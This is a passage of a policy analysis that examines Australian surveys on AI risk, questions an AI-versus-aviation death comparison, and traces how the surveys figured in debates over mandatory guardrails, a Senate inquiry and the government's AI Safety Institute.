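A larger problem is that Noetel describes this as the level of risk Australians "currently face", but the calculation spreads a forecast for the whole century evenly over 75 years. The forecasters didn't expect the danger to be spread evenly. Tournament estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. If such a catastrophe killed 800 million people, the expected deaths over the eight years from 2022 would be between 70 and 2,300 times the aviation toll. Both figures put the present risk far above aviation's, but the lower one is about a sixtieth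 of the figure in the article's headline.

The forecasts are also old. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than three years before Noetel was writing. Forecasters who had seen those years might give very different answers.

The comparison also sets a count of deaths in plane crashes against a forecast of deaths from AI. The 629,000 AI deaths are an average over possible futures, and on the superforecasters' own numbers there is about a 98 per cent chance that no AI catastrophe happens this century. Expected deaths are a legitimate way to compare risks, and insurers and safety regulators routinely use similar calculations, but the image of planes falling from the sky every few hours suggests that people are already dying at that rate.

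Even so, the claim that these forecasts put the risk from AI far above that from aviation is hard to overturn. An extinction risk of about 1 in 710,000 by 2100 would match 150 deaths a year, and the superforecasters' estimate was about 2,700 times higher. Even if they exaggerated the danger a hundredfold, AI would still be much more dangerous than flying. The conclusion fails only if extinction and mass death from AI are practically impossible, as some experts believe.

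### What respondents meant by aviation safety

The public's expectation and the experts' forecasts may not be about the same thing. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying may be thinking of inspections, licensed operators and crash investigations, or may mean that a particular product, such as a medical chatbot, should hardly ever fail. Very few respondents probably meant that expected deaths from AI, including those from possible extinction, should average less than 150 a year over the century.

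That total isn't quite a safety standard, because it depends on how much people fly. If the number of passengers doubled and flying stayed just as safe, deaths would double to 300 and AI would look half as bad by comparison, even though nothing about AI had changed.

The survey's trade-off results suggest that respondents were not using this measure. Half refused a 1 per cent catastrophic risk in return for large benefits. If the rest would have accepted it, at least 44 per cent of the sample both expected aviation-level safety and accepted that risk. By the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, a 1 per cent risk means 8 million expected deaths, or around 700 times the aviation toll when spread over 75 years. These people may have been consistent, since one can expect high standards in general and make an exception for an extraordinary benefit, but they can't have regarded the aviation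 death toll as a limit that AI must never exceed. The 94 per cent is good evidence that Australians want AI held to a high standard, but the 4,000-fold gap compares the forecasts with a number that the researchers chose.

### Newer expert estimates

Noetel, Saeri and Graham have since worked on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 specialists between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others said, and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. It fell to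 12 per cent if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, but they rest on a much looser definition of a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would count, as would more than US$100 billion in financial losses or very serious damage to democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was 800 times higher on deaths alone. If every catastrophe in the 21.5 per cent killed exactly one million people, the expected toll would be 43,000 deaths a year. That is about 290 times the aviation toll, well below Noetel's 4,000 times despite the higher probability. The real figure could be higher, because a million is the minimum, or lower, because a catastrophe might kill nobody. So the Delphi results can't be used to update the aviation calculation, and they don't show that experts have become more worried since 2022.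 Saeri and colleagues warn that the comparison is difficult.

The researchers also acknowledge that their panel specialised in AI risk and had no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Each person rated only risks within their own expertise, so some risks had as few as 34 raters. The Commonwealth Bank paid for the study and reviewed its design. Adding up the 18 risks could count the same disaster more than once, because the risks overlap.

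MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes a more defensible comparison with aviation. In both cases, the people most exposed to a failure are members of the public, who can do little to prevent it. Aviation deals with this through mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing. This comparison doesn't depend on a ratio of deaths, and it is probably closer to what respondents had in mind when they said AI should be as safe as flying.

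## How the surveys have been used in Australian policy debate

SARA 2024 came out while the Australian Government was deciding whether AI needed its own law. A public consultation in 2023 had drawn 510 submissions, and the government published an interim response in January 2024. According to *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the final report of an Australian Senate inquiry, the government conceded in that response that existing laws don't adequately prevent harm from AI. The government said it would consider mandatory obligations for high-risk AI and leave low-risk uses largely alone.

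### The authors' criticism

Noetel and colleagues argued in March 2024 that this fell short of what the public wanted. They called the government's approach "targeted and voluntary", and said their survey showed support for a "regulation-first" one. They also saw a gap between the risks that government and the media tend to discuss and those that Australians consider most important. They suggested seven measures:

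- an AI safety lab able to audit or monitor the most advanced systems
- a dedicated AI regulator
- robust standards and guidelines for responsible AI development
- independent audits of high-risk systems
- corporate liability and redress for harm
- more public investment in AI safety research
- public involvement in decisions about AI governance.

"Targeted" was a fair description, since the government meant to regulate only high-risk AI, but "voluntary" was only partly accurate. The interim response planned a voluntary safety standard and voluntary labels for AI-generated material, but it also made mandatory safeguards an immediate focus. In February, the industry minister announced a temporary expert group whose tasks included advising on those safeguards. The article mentions an advisory body but not the possibility of mandatory rules. However, the government had promised only to consider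 such rules, which many people who want regulation would find inadequate.

The published survey results directly support three of the seven measures. A large majority wanted a regulator, and at least a quarter of respondents put safety audits and corporate liability among their top three priorities. The other four rest mainly on the authors' judgement about how to reduce the risks, so someone could accept the survey results and still prefer different policies.

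### The guardrails paper

The clearest official use of SARA 2024 is in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails that the Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in September 2024. The introduction says that "the community expects governments to safeguard the safety and security of AI systems", and a footnote cites the survey as the source. The survey easily supports this cautious claim. None of the paper's other 111 footnotes cites SARA, and the text gives no percentages from the survey.

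The survey was cited as evidence that the public would probably welcome a policy already under way, but the citation doesn't show that the survey changed that policy. In January, before the survey had any results, the government had already committed to considering mandatory guardrails. The department based its case on the consultation, the expert group's advice and the laws that the European Union and Canada were adopting or considering.

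The department also emphasised different risks from the ones that worried respondents most. It gave five main examples of harm that AI had already caused, before turning to deepfakes and chatbots. Four involved bias, such as recruitment software that discriminated by gender or ethnicity, but bias was among the lowest-ranked worries in SARA 2024. The department had good reason to emphasise bias, because biased software has already hurt people. By contrast, it wrote that the likelihood and severity of humans losing control of AI remained unclear because little research had assessed them.

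The ten proposed guardrails would apply to organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. These organisations would have to:

1. publish who is accountable for the system and how they will comply
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect the system and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test it before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure humans can oversee it and intervene
6. tell people when AI is making decisions about them, talking to them or producing content
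7. let people challenge its use or its results
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. carry out a conformity assessment, which checks compliance with the guardrails.

The department proposed applying these duties to all general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. Developers would have to test their models by trying to bring out dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large, leading model that might have such capabilities would have to tell the government. These proposals came closest to the top priority in the survey, preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes.

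The department set out three ways to turn the guardrails into law.

| Option | How it would work | Who would enforce it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain-specific | Add the guardrails to existing laws, one sector at a time | Existing regulators | Gaps and inconsistent rules between sectors |
| 2. Framework law | Define the guardrails once, then amend other laws to refer to them | Existing regulators | Still limited by the scope of those other laws, so it may not reach developers |
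| 3. AI Act | Create one law with its own enforceable duties | An independent AI regulator, either new or an existing body with wider powers | Possible overlap with existing laws, and the time and cost of establishing a regulator |

Only option 3 included the dedicated regulator that Noetel and colleagues wanted. Even that option might not have included the independent audits they wanted, because the department was considering letting developers do their own conformity assessments.

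SARA 2024 doesn't show which option the public would prefer. Respondents said whether they wanted a new regulator, but the published results don't compare that with giving existing regulators more power. Someone who wants AI regulated as carefully as medicines might be satisfied with any option that achieved this.

### The Senate inquiry and the campaign for an AI Safety Institute

The Senate began its inquiry into AI on 26 March 2024, less than three weeks after the survey results came out. Ready Research and Slattery made separate submissions. The Senate report cites both among six examples of support for an oversight body such as an AI Safety Institute. A third is Australians for AI Safety, whose spokesperson, Greg Sadler, runs the charity Good Ancestors. The six submissions were therefore not all independent of one another, although they also included ones from the technology company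 Infosys and an academic research centre.

The charity Good Ancestors used the survey most directly. Its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* lists the survey as a key resource and describes the charity's submission. The submission opened with public attitudes, then explained how Australia could establish an institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research on their safety and work with its counterparts overseas.

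Through that submission, SARA 2024 reached the Senate's final report. The committee recorded Good Ancestors' statement that a University of Queensland survey had found "strong public interest" in auditing AI, and that mandatory audits before release were the second most selected priority. The ranking is consistent with the survey's summaries, which list audits directly after the top priority. But the summaries show only that at least a quarter of respondents chose audits, so most may have left them out of their top three.

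The campaigners' wording was looser elsewhere. In *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a press release from August 2024, Australians for AI Safety wrote that "most respondents said" the government should focus on preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. Respondents to the survey chose this priority more often than any other, but that doesn't mean most of them chose it. If 45 per cent had chosen it and no other option had got more than 40, it would have come first without a majority. A majority is possible, since everyone had three choices, but the published summaries don't report one.

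The release also gives reasons for an institute that don't depend on public opinion. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia and other countries had committed to "create or expand" such bodies. Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had already moved to do so. A Microsoft executive told the inquiry that Australia would benefit from joining them. Soroush Pour, who runs a company that tests AI models, said an institute could help create an export industry. His company might profit from that, but the support shows the idea had backing well beyond people worried about extinction.

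The committee reported in November 2024. Its first recommendation was a dedicated AI law along the lines of option 3, and its third was to classify general-purpose models explicitly as high-risk. It argued that changing laws one at a time would leave gaps and that lawmakers would struggle to keep so many laws up to date. It was also unimpressed by Amazon, Google and Meta, which had avoided questions about the data they used to train their models. None of these reasons relied on opinion polls, and there is little sign that the survey led the committee to its conclusion, although it was the one the researchers wanted.

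### The case for relying on existing laws

The strongest institutional opponent of the guardrails was the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy. In an interim report in August 2025, it urged the government to pause work on them until reviews had established where existing laws fell short. It wanted AI-specific regulation only where the government could neither adapt existing laws nor write rules that applied to all technologies. In Noetel's summary, the Commission reasoned that badly designed rules could slow innovation and waste productivity gains, and that Australia already has privacy, consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws.

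Coalition senators, then in opposition, had taken much the same position in their dissent from the 2024 Australian Senate report. They didn't rule out an AI Act, but thought one would inevitably hurt private-sector productivity when productivity growth was already close to zero. They pointed to forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy.

Several submissions to the inquiry gave more specific reasons. The Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, said existing discrimination law already covers new technology. An employer who breaks that law is still at fault if software made the decision. Finlay favoured adapting current laws where possible and adding specific rules for any gaps. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that Europe's AI law overlaps with its data protection law, so companies might have to satisfy two sets of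 similar requirements. The Australian Institute of Company Directors cited earlier advice from the Productivity Commission against rules that were stricter than, or inconsistent with, those overseas. Australia imports most of its advanced AI, and under such rules developers might release products there late or not at all.

Some gaps in the law are already known. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources found that many existing laws apply to businesses that use AI but not to the companies that develop it. Many also punish harm after it happens, which is little help if the harm spreads quickly or can't be undone. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can be liable for using it badly, but may have no way to inspect how the developer trained it.

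The Productivity Commission and supporters of an AI Act would both accept new law to fill a gap that existing law can't. They disagree about what to do while the extent of the gaps is uncertain. The Commission would finish reviewing existing law first, because unnecessary rules are costly and hard to remove. Supporters of an AI Act would legislate sooner, because a serious accident might happen before the reviews are complete. The surveys are relevant to how much risk the public will tolerate in the meantime, but they can't show whether the law has gaps, especially as few Australians know what the current rules are.

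### Noetel's reply

In January 2026, Noetel used the SARA 2025 results on trust and regulation to respond to the Productivity Commission. Noetel argued that distrust, rather than over-regulation, was holding back adoption, in which case stricter rules would lead more people to use AI.

Noetel was using new data to defend a position similar to one the government had once taken. The government's 2023 discussion paper attributed Australia's slow adoption of AI partly to low public trust, and the guardrails paper repeated the point a year later.

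The argument depends on three claims: distrust stops people from using AI, regulation makes them trust it, and the extra trust changes what they do. SARA 2025 covered the first two, but only through self-reports. People who say privacy worries keep them from using AI may have no use for it, and those who welcome independent audits may never hear that one has taken place.

Even a strong link between distrust and low use would not prove that distrust causes low use. People who rarely use AI may distrust it because it is unfamiliar, and age or education could affect both. Researchers could test this better by offering people a real AI product, telling a randomly chosen half that it had passed mandatory safety testing, and counting how many in each half used it. They could also compare how adoption changed over the same period in countries that passed a new law and countries that didn't.

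The survey also asked individuals, whereas much of the policy debate is about businesses. The guardrails paper, for example, blamed low trust for slow adoption "by businesses and organisations". A company deciding whether to buy an AI system has to consider the price, its staff's skills and who will be liable for mistakes. Customers' distrust may influence that decision, but SARA 2025 can't show how much. Clear rules might encourage adoption by settling who is liable, or they might add enough paperwork to deter a small firm.

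One result even supports the Productivity Commission's approach. Privacy was the most common barrier to AI adoption in the survey, and Australia already has a Privacy Act. If privacy is the main problem, strengthening that law could increase adoption more than a new AI Act would.

Noetel makes a better argument in the same article, one that doesn't depend on how regulation affects adoption. Most respondents put managing risks first and would accept a long delay for safety. A government could reasonably respect those preferences even if the new rules slowed adoption. Surveys are much better suited to measuring what people value than to predicting the effects of a law.

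### What the government did

On 25 November 2025, the government announced an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding, planned to start in early 2026. A week later, it published its National AI Plan, which did not go ahead with the ten mandatory guardrails. The plan relies mainly on existing laws and regulators, while the institute monitors and tests advanced AI and advises regulators on its risks. On whether AI needed its own law, the government's position was much closer to the Productivity Commission's than to that of the Senate committee or the researchers who ran the survey. The government had already made this choice when it responded to the committee in March 2026, 16 months after the committee's report.

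The institute is the closest match to any of the 2024 requests, since an AI safety lab was first on the list. It can also contribute to safety research, which was another request. But it is not a regulator, and the plan did not make independent audits compulsory. The earlier voluntary safety standard only partly met the request for robust standards, because companies could ignore it.

SARA 2025 is very unlikely to have led to the institute, because its results came out only that month. SARA 2024 is a more plausible influence. For more than a year, campaigners had used it to argue for an institute, and politicians may have found the idea easier to support because they knew voters were worried. But the government also had to consider its Seoul commitment, the example of its allies and encouragement from industry. No public document attributes the decision to the survey, and the government might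 well have made the same decision without it.

By January 2026, Noetel was asking for the safeguards that SARA 2025 had tested, including mandatory safety testing and independent audits. In the article, he welcomed the planned institute and did not repeat the call for a dedicated regulator. These requests are narrower than the 2024 list and would fit more easily alongside existing regulators. But mandatory testing would still need a change in the law, because the National AI Plan did not require developers to submit their models to the institute before release.
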